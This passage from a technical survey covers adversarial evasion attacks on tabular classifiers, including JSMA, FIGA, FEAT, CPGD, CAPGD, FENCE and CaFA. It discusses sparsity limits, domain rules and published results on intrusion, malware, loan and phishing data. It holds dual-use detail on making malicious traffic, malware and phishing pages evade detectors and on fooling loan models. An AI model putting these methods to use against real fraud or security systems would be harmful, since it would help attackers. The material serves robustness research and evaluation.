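JSMA doesn't bound the size of the change, except by each feature's range. The sign of θ also determines in advance whether JSMA increases or decreases every feature it changes. Suppose the acceptance score rises by 0.4 per scaled unit of income and falls by 0.6 per scaled unit of open accounts. With a positive θ, JSMA can raise income but can't reduce the number of accounts, which would raise the score more. Sheatsley and colleagues' adaptive version considers both directions for each feature.

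They also added constraints learned from the data. In their network tables, the transport protocol (TCP, UDP or ICMP) determines which other features a connection can have. A feature is allowed with a protocol if at least one training row contains both. Suppose the attack changes the service of a UDP connection to FTP, which occurs only with TCP. The algorithm then switches the protocol to TCP, zeroes every feature that TCP doesn't allow, and lets later steps change only the features that TCP allows. These extra changes all count towards ℓ0.

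Sheatsley and colleagues attacked a neural network with about 77% accuracy on NSL-KDD, a standard dataset for intrusion detection. Across 3,884 malicious connections, the attack got the network to classify at least 99% of each category as benign. It changed 4.18 features on average, which they report as 3.39% of the total. That percentage fits the 123 encoded columns rather than the 41 original features, so a switch of protocol counts as two changes.

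The attack's constraints are fairly weak because they record which features occur together, but not whether their values are consistent. Sheatsley and colleagues mention that some timing features in this dataset are direct inverses of each other, such as the shares of connections to the same service and to different services. An attack can change one of these without the other and not break a learned constraint. The success rate therefore shows how sensitive this 2020 model was, but not how many of the altered rows a real connection could produce.

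Another experiment let the attacker control only a random subset of the 41 features, treating each category as a single feature. It used the 317 malicious rows the model was most confident about and tried 55,723 subsets. The success rate began to fall when the attacker controlled only about 12 features, and was still just under 50% with five. An attacker who can choose the best five would presumably do better.

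### Starting with many changes and removing them

The ℓ0 version of the Carlini–Wagner attack works in the opposite direction to JSMA. It first finds a successful perturbation that may change every feature, and then freezes features one by one:

1. Run the ℓ2 attack on all features that aren't frozen.
2. For each feature, multiply its change by the gradient at the altered row. This estimates how much the change contributes to the misclassification.
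3. Return the feature with the smallest contribution to its original value and freeze it there.
4. Repeat until the ℓ2 attack fails, then return the last perturbation that worked.

Suppose the attack raises income by 0.30 (gradient 2), lowers the number of open accounts by 0.10 (gradient −5) and lowers the loan by 0.25 (gradient −0.4). Multiplying each change by its gradient gives contributions of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1. The loan contributes least, so the attack freezes it, even though it changed more than the number of accounts. The attack then recalculates the changes to income and accounts, which may have to grow to make up for the frozen loan.

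This method has no fixed magnitude limit, but the ℓ2 attack is designed to keep the remaining changes small. The method's main weakness is that it never unfreezes a feature, even one that would have worked well with the features that remain at the end. CaFA, an attack in the next section that obeys domain rules, also freezes features to reduce how many it changes.

Croce and Hein compared JSMA and Carlini–Wagner with their own method, CornerSearch, on the first 1,000 test images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. JSMA changed 83.9 pixels on average and succeeded on 99.6% of images. Carlini–Wagner changed 46.0 and succeeded on 87.9%, while CornerSearch changed only 9.2 and succeeded on 97.4%. CornerSearch tries extreme values for each pixel separately, ranks the results, and then tests random combinations that favour the highest-ranked changes. It doesn't commit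 to any pixel early on, which may be why it changed fewer pixels than the two methods that do. These results are from 2019 and cover only images, and tables with a few dozen features leave less room for such large differences.

### FIGA: ranking features before the attack

The feature importance guided attack, or FIGA, chooses its features from the data alone, without looking at the model. Gressel, Hegde and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Importance Guided Attack, a Model Agnostic Adversarial Attack for Tabular Datasets*, designed it for phishing websites that want to pass as legitimate ones. The attacker needs to know which features the model uses and their average values in each class. The attack has five steps:

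1. Rank the features by how well they separate the classes, using a standard method such as information gain.
2. For each feature, compare the class averages to find the direction that leads towards the target class.
3. Scale the features to lie between 0 and 1.
4. Move each of the top n features in its direction by ε/n times the sum of the row's scaled values, and clip the result to the range from 0 to 1.
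5. Undo the scaling and round whole-number features back towards their original values.

Suppose the scaled values in a row add up to 3 and ε is 0.2. The total movement before clipping is then 0.6, so each changed feature moves by 0.2 if n = 3 and by 0.1 if n = 6. FIGA therefore bounds both the number of changed features and the total ℓ1 movement. But the bound on movement depends on the row, so an applicant whose scaled values add up to 6 can be moved twice as far as one whose values add up to 3.

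LowProFool avoids changing important features because an expert might check them, while FIGA changes them first. If only a few changes are possible, FIGA's choice makes more sense, because a few small changes to unimportant features probably won't affect the model's prediction.

Gressel and colleagues tested the attack on models trained on 348,739 web addresses with 52 features. The success rate was 100% against both logistic regression (n = 6, ε = 0.246) and a neural network (n = 7, ε = 0.57). Against a random forest, a decision tree and XGBoost, the attack needed to change 20 to 25 features with an ε of 4.0 to reach success rates of 96.2% to 99.5%. With ε = 4.0, the permitted movement is four times the sum of the row's scaled values, so many of the changed features probably reached the end of their range. These success rates come from the best settings in a large search and from rows that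 the attacker could edit freely.

FIGA treats each one-hot column as a separate yes-or-no feature, so it can switch on a second category without switching off the first. Its rounding rule prevents most such cases, because a category changes only if its column moves by a full unit. For example, a column that rises from 0 to 0.8 goes back to 0.

### Greedy search over categories

With purely categorical data, an attacker can try every change to a single feature, keep the best one and repeat. But the best second change may depend on the first, and an early choice can turn out to be a mistake. Forward stepwise greedy search deals with this by testing each new feature together with every subset of the features it has already changed. The number of subsets doubles with each change, so the search tests each candidate for the fifth feature with 16 subsets.

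Wang and colleagues' attack, later known as OMPGS, reduces the number of features to test. It borrows from orthogonal matching pursuit, a method for explaining a signal with as few components as possible. The attack treats the zeros and ones of the category columns as continuous numbers and computes the model's gradient with respect to them. It then ranks the features by the size of this gradient and runs the greedy search only on the top L. This requires white-box access, and the number of subsets still doubles with each change.

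Bao, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Efficient and Domain-Agnostic Evasion Attack with High-dimensional Categorical Inputs*, replace the greedy search with a bandit algorithm. The name comes from a gambler who has to choose between slot machines with unknown payouts. In their attack, FEAT, changing a feature corresponds to playing a machine. The reward is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct class, plus 1 to keep it from being negative. FEAT selects the top L features by gradient, tries the alternatives for each one, and then repeatedly changes the feature with the highest value of

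B = μ + √(α · v · log t / m) + log t / m

Here μ and v are the mean and variance of the feature's rewards, m is the number of times FEAT has tried the feature, t is the current round, and α sets how much FEAT explores. The last two terms are larger for features FEAT has tried less often. After k/3 rounds, FEAT recomputes the gradients and starts with a new list.

Suppose three features have mean rewards of 1.3, 1.2 and 0.9 after one try each, and the variances are zero. In round 1, log t is zero, so FEAT changes the first feature. In round 2, log t is 0.69. The first feature now has two tries, so it scores 1.3 + 0.35 = 1.65 if its mean stays the same. The second scores 1.2 + 0.69 = 1.89, so FEAT changes it. With k = 6, the algorithm would then restart. So for small limits, the bandit rule does little more than choose the best feature and then the second best.

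Bao and colleagues tested the attacks on four datasets. The table gives the success rate and the average number of model queries per attacked row for each dataset except the Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses.

| Data and limit | Greedy search | OMPGS | FEAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion logs, k = 5 | 80%, 37,000 queries | 77%, 127 | 92%, 111 |
| Malware, k = 14 | 88%, 213,256 | 80%, 27,758 | 91%, 5,923 |
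| Health records, k = 6 | 84%, 58,000 | 94%, 35 | 94%, 20 |

FEAT clearly needs less computation than the greedy search, but it's less clear why it also succeeds more often, since the greedy search tests far more combinations. Some of the greedy search's failures may be timeouts, because each attack had at most 1,000 seconds per row and the greedy search took 435 seconds on average for malware and 482 for health records.

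FEAT also has a bound on its regret, the reward it loses by not always choosing the best feature. But this bound compares FEAT with the best single feature in the list, not with the best set of k features. It also assumes that rewards stay roughly stable, although changing one feature can alter the effect of changing another. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof for changing rewards, and rely on experiments and frequent restarts instead.

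None of the three attacks bounds magnitude, which has no obvious meaning for unordered categories. They also need domain rules as an extra input. In the malware data, each row holds 5,000 yes-or-no signatures of a program's behaviour, and a row with 14 of them changed may not match any working program. The models, from 2022, were a convolutional network for malware and recurrent networks for the other data.

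An attack can avoid the search by using probabilities. M-Attack, described in the previous section, gives each category a probability and draws rows from the resulting distribution. If qᵢ is the probability that feature i keeps its original category, the expected number of changed features is Σ(1 − qᵢ), which a gradient method can reduce. But this limits the number of changes only on average. If four features each have a 50% chance of changing, the expected number is two, yet 31% of the draws change three or four. An attacker with a strict limit of k = 2 has to discard those draws.

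### Changing features that belong together

All of these methods count changes without asking whether they make sense together. Kuriabov, Miller and Li (2026), in *Optimized Instance Alteration for Explaining and Assessing Robustness of Classifiers*, propose a penalty that makes it cheaper to change related features. They call it XA-L0, for "explainability-aware". For a perturbation δ, the penalty is

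Σ Wᵢⱼ · σ(|δᵢ|) · σ(|δⱼ|), summed over pairs of different features

The function σ is a smooth approximation of whether a feature has changed. It is 0 for no change, 0.24 for a change of 0.05 standard deviations and 0.99 for a change of 0.5. In one version, the weight Wᵢⱼ is 1 minus the pair's absolute correlation, divided by the largest absolute correlation in the data. The attacker minimises this penalty together with the squared ℓ2 distance and a loss for the desired class, then resets every change below 0.05.

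Suppose open and total accounts have a correlation of 0.8, the highest in the table, while income and open accounts have a correlation of 0.2. Under XA-L0, changing both account counts adds no penalty, because the pair's weight is zero. Changing income and open accounts by 0.5 each adds a penalty of 0.75 × 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.73. Changing a single feature also adds no penalty, since it forms no pair.

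The penalty ignores the direction of a change. Raising open accounts while lowering total accounts is penalized no more than raising both, even though it can break a relation constraint. The Mahalanobis length from the previous section distinguishes the two cases. XA-L0 also sets no hard limit on the number or size of changes, so the evaluator has to adjust the penalty weights until the results look right. Such penalties don't always keep the number of changes small, and a later section covers attacks in a compressed representation of the data where the penalties failed to do so.

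Kuriabov and colleagues tested the method on seven tabular datasets with small neural networks. They started with rows that the model had misclassified and looked for changes that would correct the prediction. The search works the same way as an attack, but the results are not success rates against correctly classified rows. These are the average numbers of changed features at a typical ℓ2 distance:

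| Dataset (features) | XA-L0 | Smooth count + ℓ2 | ℓ2 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer (30) | 7.5 | 16.7 | 28.2 |
| Coil2000, insurance (85) | 13.8 | 31.6 | 80.7 |
| Red wine quality (11) | 5.5 | 7.3 | 10.5 |
| Iris (4) | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |

XA-L0 changes fewer features on most of the data, and the reduction is largest where features are strongly correlated. But the method in the middle column is a weak baseline, since it still changes more than half of the breast-cancer features. The experiments don't include JSMA or freezing.

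Kuriabov and colleagues also describe an insurance customer whose estimated probability of buying a policy rose from 0.43 to 0.50 after three changes, where a competing method needed eight. They had divided the 85 features into nine related groups, and the three changes came from different groups: relationship status, a brand-related attribute and contributions to trailer insurance. In this case, the penalty reduced the number of changes but did not confine them to related features.

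### Fewer changes are often larger

Suppose a linear model has 30 features, and a one-unit change in any of them raises the acceptance score by 1. The applicant needs an increase of 0.6. Spreading it over all 30 features takes a change of 0.02 in each, with an ℓ2 length of 0.11. If only k = 3 features can change, each has to move by 0.2, and the length is 0.35. With k = 1, a single feature has to move by 0.6. If that feature is income with a range of 200,000, the applicant's income has to rise from 48,000 to 168,000.

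Forging a payslip for 168,000 may take no more work than forging one for 52,000, but a loan officer is much more likely to question it. In images, changes to a few pixels can also be easy to notice. In one of Croce and Hein's examples, the attack changed only 0.04% of the pixels, but they stood out clearly against their surroundings.

Adding a magnitude limit prevents such extremes but may leave no possible attack. With ε = 0.1, changing three features can raise the score by at most 0.3, and the applicant would need to change six. Reporting success for only one pair of k and ε can easily hide this trade-off, so a grid of values is more useful.

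Counting changed features also ignores how hard each one is to change. Choosing another loan purpose from a list takes a second, while claiming a false income requires supporting documents, yet each counts as one of the k allowed changes.

### Should derived fields count?

A new term also brings a new instalment, so two fields change although the applicant makes only one choice. Three ways of counting give different answers:

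| Change | Encoded columns | Fields on the row | Choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose from "car" to "medical" | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Term from 36 to 60, with the new instalment | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| One new account: open 9 to 10, total 10 to 11 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| New purpose and higher income | 3 | 2 | 2 |

When counting changed features, Sheatsley and colleagues include those that their rules force to change. A defender can then see how much of the row an attack alters, which matters if a detector compares new rows with old ones. Counting these changes also prevents an attack from appearing sparse only because the evaluator ignored some of its changes.

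But the main argument for a sparsity limit is about the attacker's effort, and the attacker spends none on recalculating the instalment, because the bank's software does it. By that argument, k should count only the attacker's choices. The evaluator can write the row as x = g(u), where u holds the fields the applicant fills in and g computes the rest, and then limit the number of changed entries in u.

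The difference can be large when one action affects many features. Gressel and colleagues give the example of a phishing site that adds images and links to look legitimate, which also increases the amount of text and the number of link tags. They call these side-effect features. When they built actual web pages, they added only invisible elements so that the pages looked the same to visitors. They report an average success rate for these pages of 13.05% in the abstract and 52% in the introduction, without explaining the discrepancy. Both are well below the 94% for rows that the attacker could edit freely.

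Counting changed fields can also understate the attacker's effort. Dyrmishi and colleagues mention total debt as the sum of mortgage debt and credit-card debt. If a model uses only the total, just one feature has to change, but the applicant might have to pay off several debts to change it. Any two of these three fields determine the third, so evaluators have to decide which fields to count as the attacker's choices. The best basis for that decision is what the attacker actually submits or does. Reporting both the number of changed fields and the number of choices makes results easier to compare across papers.

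The decision affects the search as well as the score. Suppose a longer term alone lowers the acceptance score by 0.05, while the resulting smaller instalment raises it by 0.12. JSMA evaluates each feature separately, so it would reject the longer term. An attack that counts choices has to add both effects, which gives the longer term a net gain of 0.07.

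## Obeying domain rules in gradient attacks

There is a strong case for putting feasibility ahead of the size of a change and the number of changed features. An applicant can submit a feasible row that is far from the original, but cannot apply for a loan term of 37.2 months, even though that is close to 36. Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, argue that infeasible adversarial examples pose no risk because any careful system can discard them. In their tests on network and phishing data, up to 82% of the adversarial examples from existing attacks broke at least one rule.

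The attacks in this section limit the perturbation as well as requiring feasibility. Without that limit, a loan applicant could copy every answer from someone the lender accepted. The resulting row would be feasible and the model would accept it, but this would reveal nothing about the model's weaknesses. The attacks differ mainly in when they enforce the rules: within the gradient, while updating groups of linked features, or after the attack has finished.

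### Turning rules into penalties

A gradient attack needs a penalty that shrinks as a row gets closer to obeying a rule. Simonetto and colleagues define a small language for writing rules with features, constants, arithmetic and comparisons. A program translates each rule into such a penalty, which is zero when the rule holds.

| Rule | Penalty |
|---|---|
| a ≤ b | max(0, a − b) |
| a < b | max(0, a − b + τ), with τ a tiny positive number |
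| a = b | \|a − b\| |
| a is one of b₁, …, bₖ | the smallest \|a − bᵢ\| |
| A and B | penalty of A + penalty of B |
| A or B | the smaller of the two penalties |

The language can also express conditional rules, since "if A then B" means "not A, or B". A rule can refer to a feature's original value too. In the botnet data, for example, an attacker can add network connections but not remove any, so the new number of connections must be at least the original number.

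Suppose an altered loan application lists 11 open accounts but only 8 accounts in total, and has a term of 37.2 months when the nearest permitted term is 36. The accounts add a penalty of 3 and the term adds 1.2. If the instalment is also 100 too high, the total penalty is 104.2, nearly all of it from the instalment. The evaluator therefore has to scale the rule penalties as well as the features.

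Another drawback of the penalty for the term is that it pushes any value below 48 months back towards 36. An attack has to get the term past that midpoint before the penalty pushes it towards 60.

### CPGD: penalties and repair

Constrained projected gradient descent, or CPGD, subtracts the penalties from the loss that PGD maximises. It repeats this step:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(R(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(h(xₜ), y) − Σ ∇penalty(xₜ, ω))))

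The sum runs over the rules ω with convex penalties, whose local minima are all global. The repair function R handles rules without a convex penalty, such as a choice between two terms, by resetting feature values after the step. Π then brings the row back within the distance limit ε.

This example repeats the earlier PGD step on the loan application (α = 0.05, features scaled by range), then repairs the result. Loan amounts range from 0 to 40,000 and instalments from 0 to 1,500.

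| Feature | Original | After the gradient step | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 48,000 | 58,000 | 58,000 |
| Loan | 12,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Term | 36 | 37.2 | 36 |
| Instalment | 398.57 | 323.57 | 332.14 |
| Purpose | car | 0.95 car, 0.05 medical | car |
| Open accounts | 9 | 11 | 11 |
| Total accounts | 10 | 8 | 8 |

The repair rounds the term and the purpose to their nearest valid values, then recomputes the instalment from the new loan. It leaves the accounts unchanged because "open ≤ total" has a convex penalty. But that penalty had no effect on this step because the original row obeys the rule, so the penalty and its gradient were both zero.

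In the next step the penalty does have a gradient. Suppose the loss has a gradient of 0.4 for open accounts and −0.3 for total accounts, while the penalty has gradients of 1 and −1. Subtracting gives −0.6 and 0.7, so both features reverse direction, open accounts returning to 9 and total accounts to 10. If the loss gradients and the step size stay the same, the row keeps alternating between 9 open accounts of 10 total and 11 of 8. A step a quarter as large, taken from 9 of 10, would give 9.5 of 9.5, which rounds to 10 of 10, a feasible row with one more open account.

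Rounding the term after every step also prevents small steps from ever reaching 60 months. A repair function could instead try both terms, compute the instalment for each (332.14 or 222.44), and keep the row with the higher loss. But switching to 60 months moves the term across its whole range, so the attacker would also need a large ε or a limit that exempts such choices.

Applying Π after the repair step can also undo the repair. If the repaired row is outside an ℓ2 limit, Π shrinks the whole perturbation. If the original row has 9 open accounts and the repaired row has 10, shrinking the perturbation to 60% of its length leaves 9.6 accounts.

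When Simonetto and colleagues ran CPGD on the Lending Club data, 61.7% of the altered rows satisfied the constraints and 22.0% changed the prediction, but only 9.85% did both. If the two outcomes were independent, the overlap would be about 13.6%, so the rows that fooled the model were less likely than the others to be feasible. On the botnet data, where plain PGD had fooled the model every time, CPGD changed 17.6% of predictions but produced no feasible rows.

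Raising the number of iterations from 1,000 to 2,000 hardly helped. The success rate rose to 10.75% on the loan data and stayed at zero on the botnet data. Simonetto and colleagues blame the 360 relation constraints, whose gradients may oppose one another. MOEVA, a search method covered in the next section, found a feasible adversarial example for every botnet row, so such examples did exist.

### CAPGD: adapting the step

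Simonetto and colleagues later built Constrained Adaptive PGD, or CAPGD, to fix these weaknesses. Write J for the loss minus the penalties. Each iteration works as follows:

1. Take a gradient step of size η that increases J, project the result onto the distance limit, and call it z.
2. Move 75% of the way from the current row to z, and add 25% of the previous step.
3. Project again. Then, wherever a rule sets a feature equal to an expression, recompute that feature from the others.
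4. Store the row if it has the highest J so far.
5. At certain checkpoints, decide whether to halve η.

The second step gives the attack momentum, which smooths out small reversals in the gradient. For example, if the previous iteration raised scaled income by 0.04 and z is 0.08 above the current value, scaled income rises by 0.75 × 0.08 + 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.07.

The step size η starts at 2ε. At each checkpoint, CAPGD halves η if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint increased J, or if the best J has not improved and η did not change at the last checkpoint. With the default of ten iterations, the checkpoints come at iterations 3, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, so the search starts with large steps and can soon switch to smaller ones. CAPGD runs once from the original row and once from a random point near it, in case one starting point leads to a region with no feasible rows.

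Because CAPGD repairs the row after projecting it, the equations hold but the row may end up further than ε from the original, in which case the evaluation counts it as a failure. Storing the row with the highest J is also risky, because an infeasible row with a loss of 2.0 and a penalty of 0.1 would replace a feasible one with a loss of 1.5, even if the feasible row had already fooled the model. Checking every row for success would avoid this.

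Simonetto and colleagues tested CAPGD with one component removed at a time. These are the robust accuracies of TabNet, a neural network designed for tabular data, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. WiDS is a dataset of intensive-care patients.

| Data | Full CAPGD | No repair | No start from original | No random start | No adaptive step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing addresses | 19.3% | 19.2% | 27.6% | 29.7% | 34.4% |
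| Lending Club | 6.3% | 30.4% | 33.1% | 10.8% | 7.3% |
| WiDS | 10.2% | 10.1% | 20.7% | 17.5% | 42.3% |
| Botnet | 96.1% | 96.1% | 96.1% | 96.1% | 96.1% |

Repair matters only on the loan data, probably because that data must obey equations such as the instalment formula, which a gradient step satisfies only by chance. The adaptive step matters most on the other two datasets where the attack works. On the botnet data, neither the full attack nor any reduced version succeeded against any of five networks, so a better step size does not solve the problem of many conflicting penalties.

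### FENCE: moving linked features together

An attack can avoid penalties by never leaving the feasible region. Chernikova and Oprea (2019), in *FENCE*, take this approach for networks that detect botnet traffic and malicious web domains. Engineers compute many of the features in these tables from the same underlying connections, so changing one feature usually requires changes to others. FENCE puts linked features into a family and gives each family a representative. It then repeats these steps until the prediction changes:

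1. Find the modifiable feature with the largest gradient.
2. If it belongs to a family, move the family's representative according to the representative's own gradient.
3. Recompute the other features in the family so that their rules hold.
4. If the row is now too far from the original, halve the representative's step and try again.

For a feature without a family, the attack takes an ordinary gradient step, then projects the result to satisfy an ℓ2 limit. Finally, it converts the row back into raw data, such as a list of connections.

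Suppose a connection has 10 packets and 6,000 bytes, an average of 600 bytes per packet. If FENCE raises the bytes to 7,500, it also sets the average to 750. Chernikova and Oprea have similar update procedures for ratios, fixed weighted sums, one-hot blocks, and averages that must lie between a minimum and a maximum. In one case, adding 12 connections changed a prediction from malicious to benign.

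The representative's own gradient can point the wrong way, though. Suppose the loan amount represents a family that includes the instalment, and the model's acceptance score rises by 2 for each scaled unit the instalment falls and by 0.1 for each scaled unit the loan rises on its own. FENCE selects this family because the instalment has the largest gradient, but it then raises the loan, which also raises the instalment.

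The correct calculation adds the two effects. One scaled unit of loan is 40,000, which over 36 months adds 1,328.57 to the instalment, or 0.886 scaled units. The total effect is 0.1 − 2 × 0.886 = −1.67, so the attack should lower the loan. CPGD and CAPGD have the same weakness with equations, because their gradients treat the instalment as an independent variable and the repair recomputes it only afterwards.

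FENCE also takes more work to apply to a new domain, because someone has to define the families, representatives and update procedures, whereas CPGD needs only a list of rules. Simonetto and colleagues note that FENCE's published code is closely tied to botnet data. If two rules share a feature, their families have to merge, and in a table with hundreds of overlapping rules a family could become too large to update with a simple procedure.

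### Fixing the row at the end

An attacker can also run an ordinary attack first and make the row feasible afterwards. The simplest way is to scale down the perturbation, which moves the row back towards the original, feasible one. In the loan example, the original row has 9 open accounts out of 10 in total, and the attack changed this to 11 out of 8. Multiplying the perturbation by s gives 9 + 2s open accounts out of 10 − 2s, which obeys the rule when s is at most 0.25.

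Shrinking the perturbation always works for linear inequalities, because every point between two feasible rows is also feasible. It does not work for categorical or integer features. For example, a lender may offer loan terms of 36 and 60 months but nothing in between. The smaller perturbation may also fail to fool the model.

A solver can instead search for a feasible row near the attack's output. Simonetto and colleagues ran PGD and passed its output to Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program. On the botnet data, every row became feasible, but none still fooled the model. On the loan data, the solver found a feasible row within the distance limit for only 2.4% of applications, and none of those fooled the model either. The solver uses only the rules and the distance limit, so it may reverse the changes that caused the wrong prediction.

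### Learning the rules from data

All these methods need a list of rules. Sheatsley and colleagues learn the list from the training data with an algorithm by Leslie Valiant. It starts with every possible rule of a certain form and keeps only those that every training row satisfies.

In an example adapted from their paper, the data contain SSH and DNS connections over TCP, and DNS and NTP connections over UDP. Each candidate rule requires at least one of two conditions to hold. Two of the rules that survive are:

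- The protocol is TCP, or the service is DNS or NTP.
- The protocol is UDP, or the service is SSH or DNS.

The first rule correctly forbids SSH over UDP, and the second correctly forbids NTP over TCP. A clustering algorithm first bins the values of continuous features.

The number of candidate rules grows exponentially with the number of values per feature, and using all of them would leave a set of rules that accepts only the training rows. Sheatsley and colleagues therefore allow only one value per feature in each rule, which gives the most permissive set of rules and so the strongest possible attacker.

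This simplification can remove rules that matter. In the example, the restricted candidates include "the protocol is TCP, or the service is DNS". An NTP connection over UDP breaks this rule, and at least one training row breaks each of the other five. No rules remain, so the attacker may use SSH over UDP.

After an attack, Sheatsley and colleagues project any row that breaks the learned rules as follows:

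1. For each feature, count how many rules its current value satisfies.
2. Keep the values of the features that satisfy the most rules, and free a fixed share of the rest.
3. Search for values of the free features that satisfy every rule.

The search uses DPLL, a standard algorithm for logical formulas, which tries one value at a time and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction. There may be no solution if only a few features are free to change, but if many are, the search can overwrite the changes that fooled the model.

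PGD's output often failed this projection, which Sheatsley and colleagues attribute to PGD changing many features at once. They designed the Constrained Saliency Projection, an attack that takes PGD-like steps but changes one feature at a time, like the adaptive version of JSMA. They also keep each feature within the range of values seen in the attacker's own class. Otherwise an attack could turn malicious traffic into feasible but harmless traffic.

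### CaFA: all three limits together

*CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) is a white-box attack on neural networks that combines a limit on magnitude, a reduction in the number of changed features, and learned rules. It first mines the rules, then perturbs the row, and finally projects the row onto the rules.

No numerical feature may move by more than ε times its range, with ε = 1/30 by default. For the loan application, this magnitude limit permits changes of up to 6,667 in income, 1,333 in the loan amount and one in the number of accounts. Categorical features are exempt, so the term can switch to 60 months only if the table stores it as a category.

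The perturbation algorithm, TabPGD, starts at a random point that is within the limit and satisfies the structural constraints. In each of up to 100 iterations, it moves every numerical feature by a step proportional to that feature's range, then rounds the integers and clips the row to the permitted region. It stops as soon as the prediction changes.

For categories, TabPGD adds up the gradient of each one-hot column over all iterations so far and selects the category with the largest sum:

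| Purpose | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| Home | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Medical | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The attack would select "home" after one step, but it selects "medical" after three. The row always contains one complete category. Unlike ordinary PGD, the attack can switch categories even under a small ε.

TabPGD may still change many features, so CaFA runs it repeatedly and freezes one feature after each run, as in the ℓ0 version of Carlini–Wagner. CaFA divides each feature's score by the feature's range and sums the scores of the columns in each one-hot block, so that a category counts as one feature. It stops when it can make no further progress or after 30 runs.

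### Denial constraints and the final projection

CaFA's rules are denial constraints, which database researchers use to find errors in tables. A denial constraint lists comparisons between two rows that must not all be true at once. For example, a constraint on loan data could rule out one applicant having a smaller loan than another but a higher instalment, when both have the same rate and term.

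A program called FastADC mines the constraints from the training data. It allows violations of up to 1% per constraint, so a few faulty records don't eliminate a useful rule. To keep the search manageable, Ben-Tov and colleagues let it compare each feature only with the same feature in another row, such as one loan with another.

Checking an altered row against every training row would take too long, so CaFA compares it with only one training row per constraint. It also keeps only the top 5,000 constraints, ranked by how short they are, how well the data support them and how often the data violate them. For example, the rule above might compare the altered application with a real loan of 12,000 at 12% over 36 months, whose instalment is 398.57. If the altered loan is 10,000 at the same rate and term, any instalment up to 398.57 satisfies the rule, although the only correct value is 332.14.

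For the final projection, CaFA frees the features that satisfy the fewest rules, as Sheatsley and colleagues do. But it uses binary search to find the smallest number of free features that allows a solution, up to half of the total. Freeing fewer features keeps more of the attack's changes. The Z3 solver then finds new values that satisfy the denial constraints, the structural constraints and the magnitude limit.

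### What projection costs and gains

Ben-Tov and colleagues tested CaFA on a phishing dataset with 10 features, a bank-marketing dataset with 11, and Adult with 13. These are the results of attacking plain neural networks with the version that uses freezing, averaged over three runs of 1,000 rows. "Feasible" means the row satisfied the mined denial constraints.

| Data | Stage | Fools the model | Feasible | Both |
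|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | before projection | 94.0% | 49.6% | 47.4% |
| | after projection | 63.5% | 93.3% | 58.5% |
| Bank | before projection | 78.1% | 16.2% | 16.0% |
| | after projection | 44.7% | 66.4% | 27.3% |
| Adult | before projection | 87.5% | 20.8% | 20.4% |
| | after projection | 65.2% | 61.7% | 32.4% |

The projection lowers the misclassification rate by 22 to 33 percentage points. It is still worthwhile because it makes many more rows feasible than it returns to their correct class. It also changes about one extra feature per successful row. Against TabNet, the final success rates were 44.1% for phishing, 17.6% for bank marketing and 43.7% for Adult.

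The projection depends on a good starting point. When Ben-Tov and colleagues applied the same kind of projection to plain PGD, only 2.3% of phishing rows, 14.1% of bank rows and 8.5% of Adult rows were both feasible and misclassified. They gave PGD an ε of 100, so it probably moved the rows much further than CaFA did. The gap between PGD and CaFA therefore reflects their different limits as well as their different algorithms.

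Freezing has mixed effects on success:

| Data | Feasible success, without / with freezing | Changed features, without / with freezing |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 67.0% / 58.5% | 5.5 / 3.1 |
| Bank | 28.4% / 27.3% | 6.7 / 4.1 |
| Adult | 32.5% / 32.4% | 5.1 / 3.2 |

Freezing reduces the number of changed features by roughly 40% and lowers success only slightly, except on the phishing data, where the drop is larger. If the attack skips the projection, freezing instead raises feasible success on the phishing data from 19.3% to 47.4%. A row with fewer changes has fewer chances to break a rule, so a sparsity limit can partly substitute for unwritten rules.

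### False and missing rules

Mined rules can be wrong in two ways. They may reject genuine rows, or they may accept impossible ones. To measure the first, Ben-Tov and colleagues checked how many genuine test rows satisfied all the rules. For the second, they took genuine rows, broke one of four hand-written rules in each, and counted how many of the broken rows the mined rules rejected. These are the results for the bank data:

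| Rules | Genuine rows accepted | Broken rows rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 51,000 from Valiant's algorithm | 99.1% | 7.9% |
| 100 denial constraints | 99.1% | 7.1% |
| 5,000 denial constraints (CaFA's choice) | 88.3% | 75.1% |
| 3.5 million denial constraints | 14.4% | 100% |

The rules from Valiant's algorithm miss nearly all the broken rows, which fits the earlier example where the restricted version learned nothing. CaFA's chosen rules are a compromise that rejects about one genuine customer in eight and accepts a quarter of the broken rows.

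Even some of the hand-written rules describe common patterns rather than strict limits. Under one rule, students must be single and at most 35 years old, which holds for 99.8% of the bank's customers, but a married 40-year-old student could still open an account. Rules for other datasets have similar problems. In the Lending Club experiments, Simonetto and colleagues set the bounds of each feature to the extremes in the training data, so an applicant who earns slightly more than anyone on record counts as infeasible.

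The choice of rules can matter more than the details of the attack. When CaFA uses Valiant's rules instead of denial constraints, its feasible success rate rises from 58.5% to 87.6% on the phishing data, from 27.3% to 87.8% on the bank data, and from 32.4% to 83.2% on Adult. A feasible success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many impossible rows satisfy the rules.

Errors in these attacks can bias an evaluation in either direction. Conflicting gradients and an unlucky projection make an attack miss feasible adversarial examples, so the model looks more robust than it is. An evaluator can discover this by running a stronger attack. A false rule has the same effect, but a stronger attack won't reveal it because it is bound by the same rule. A missing rule makes the model look less robust than it is, because the attack can use infeasible rows that still pass every check.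 To find a missing rule, someone has to try to produce such a row in practice.

Ben-Tov and colleagues did this for 11 real phishing pages, using the altered rows as instructions for editing the web address and the HTML code. For one page, CaFA's changes were one more character in the address, one fewer digit, and a function that opens an email. They put the function in a part of the code that never runs, so the page looked the same to visitors. In the best case, they could make about 55% of the pages evade the model.

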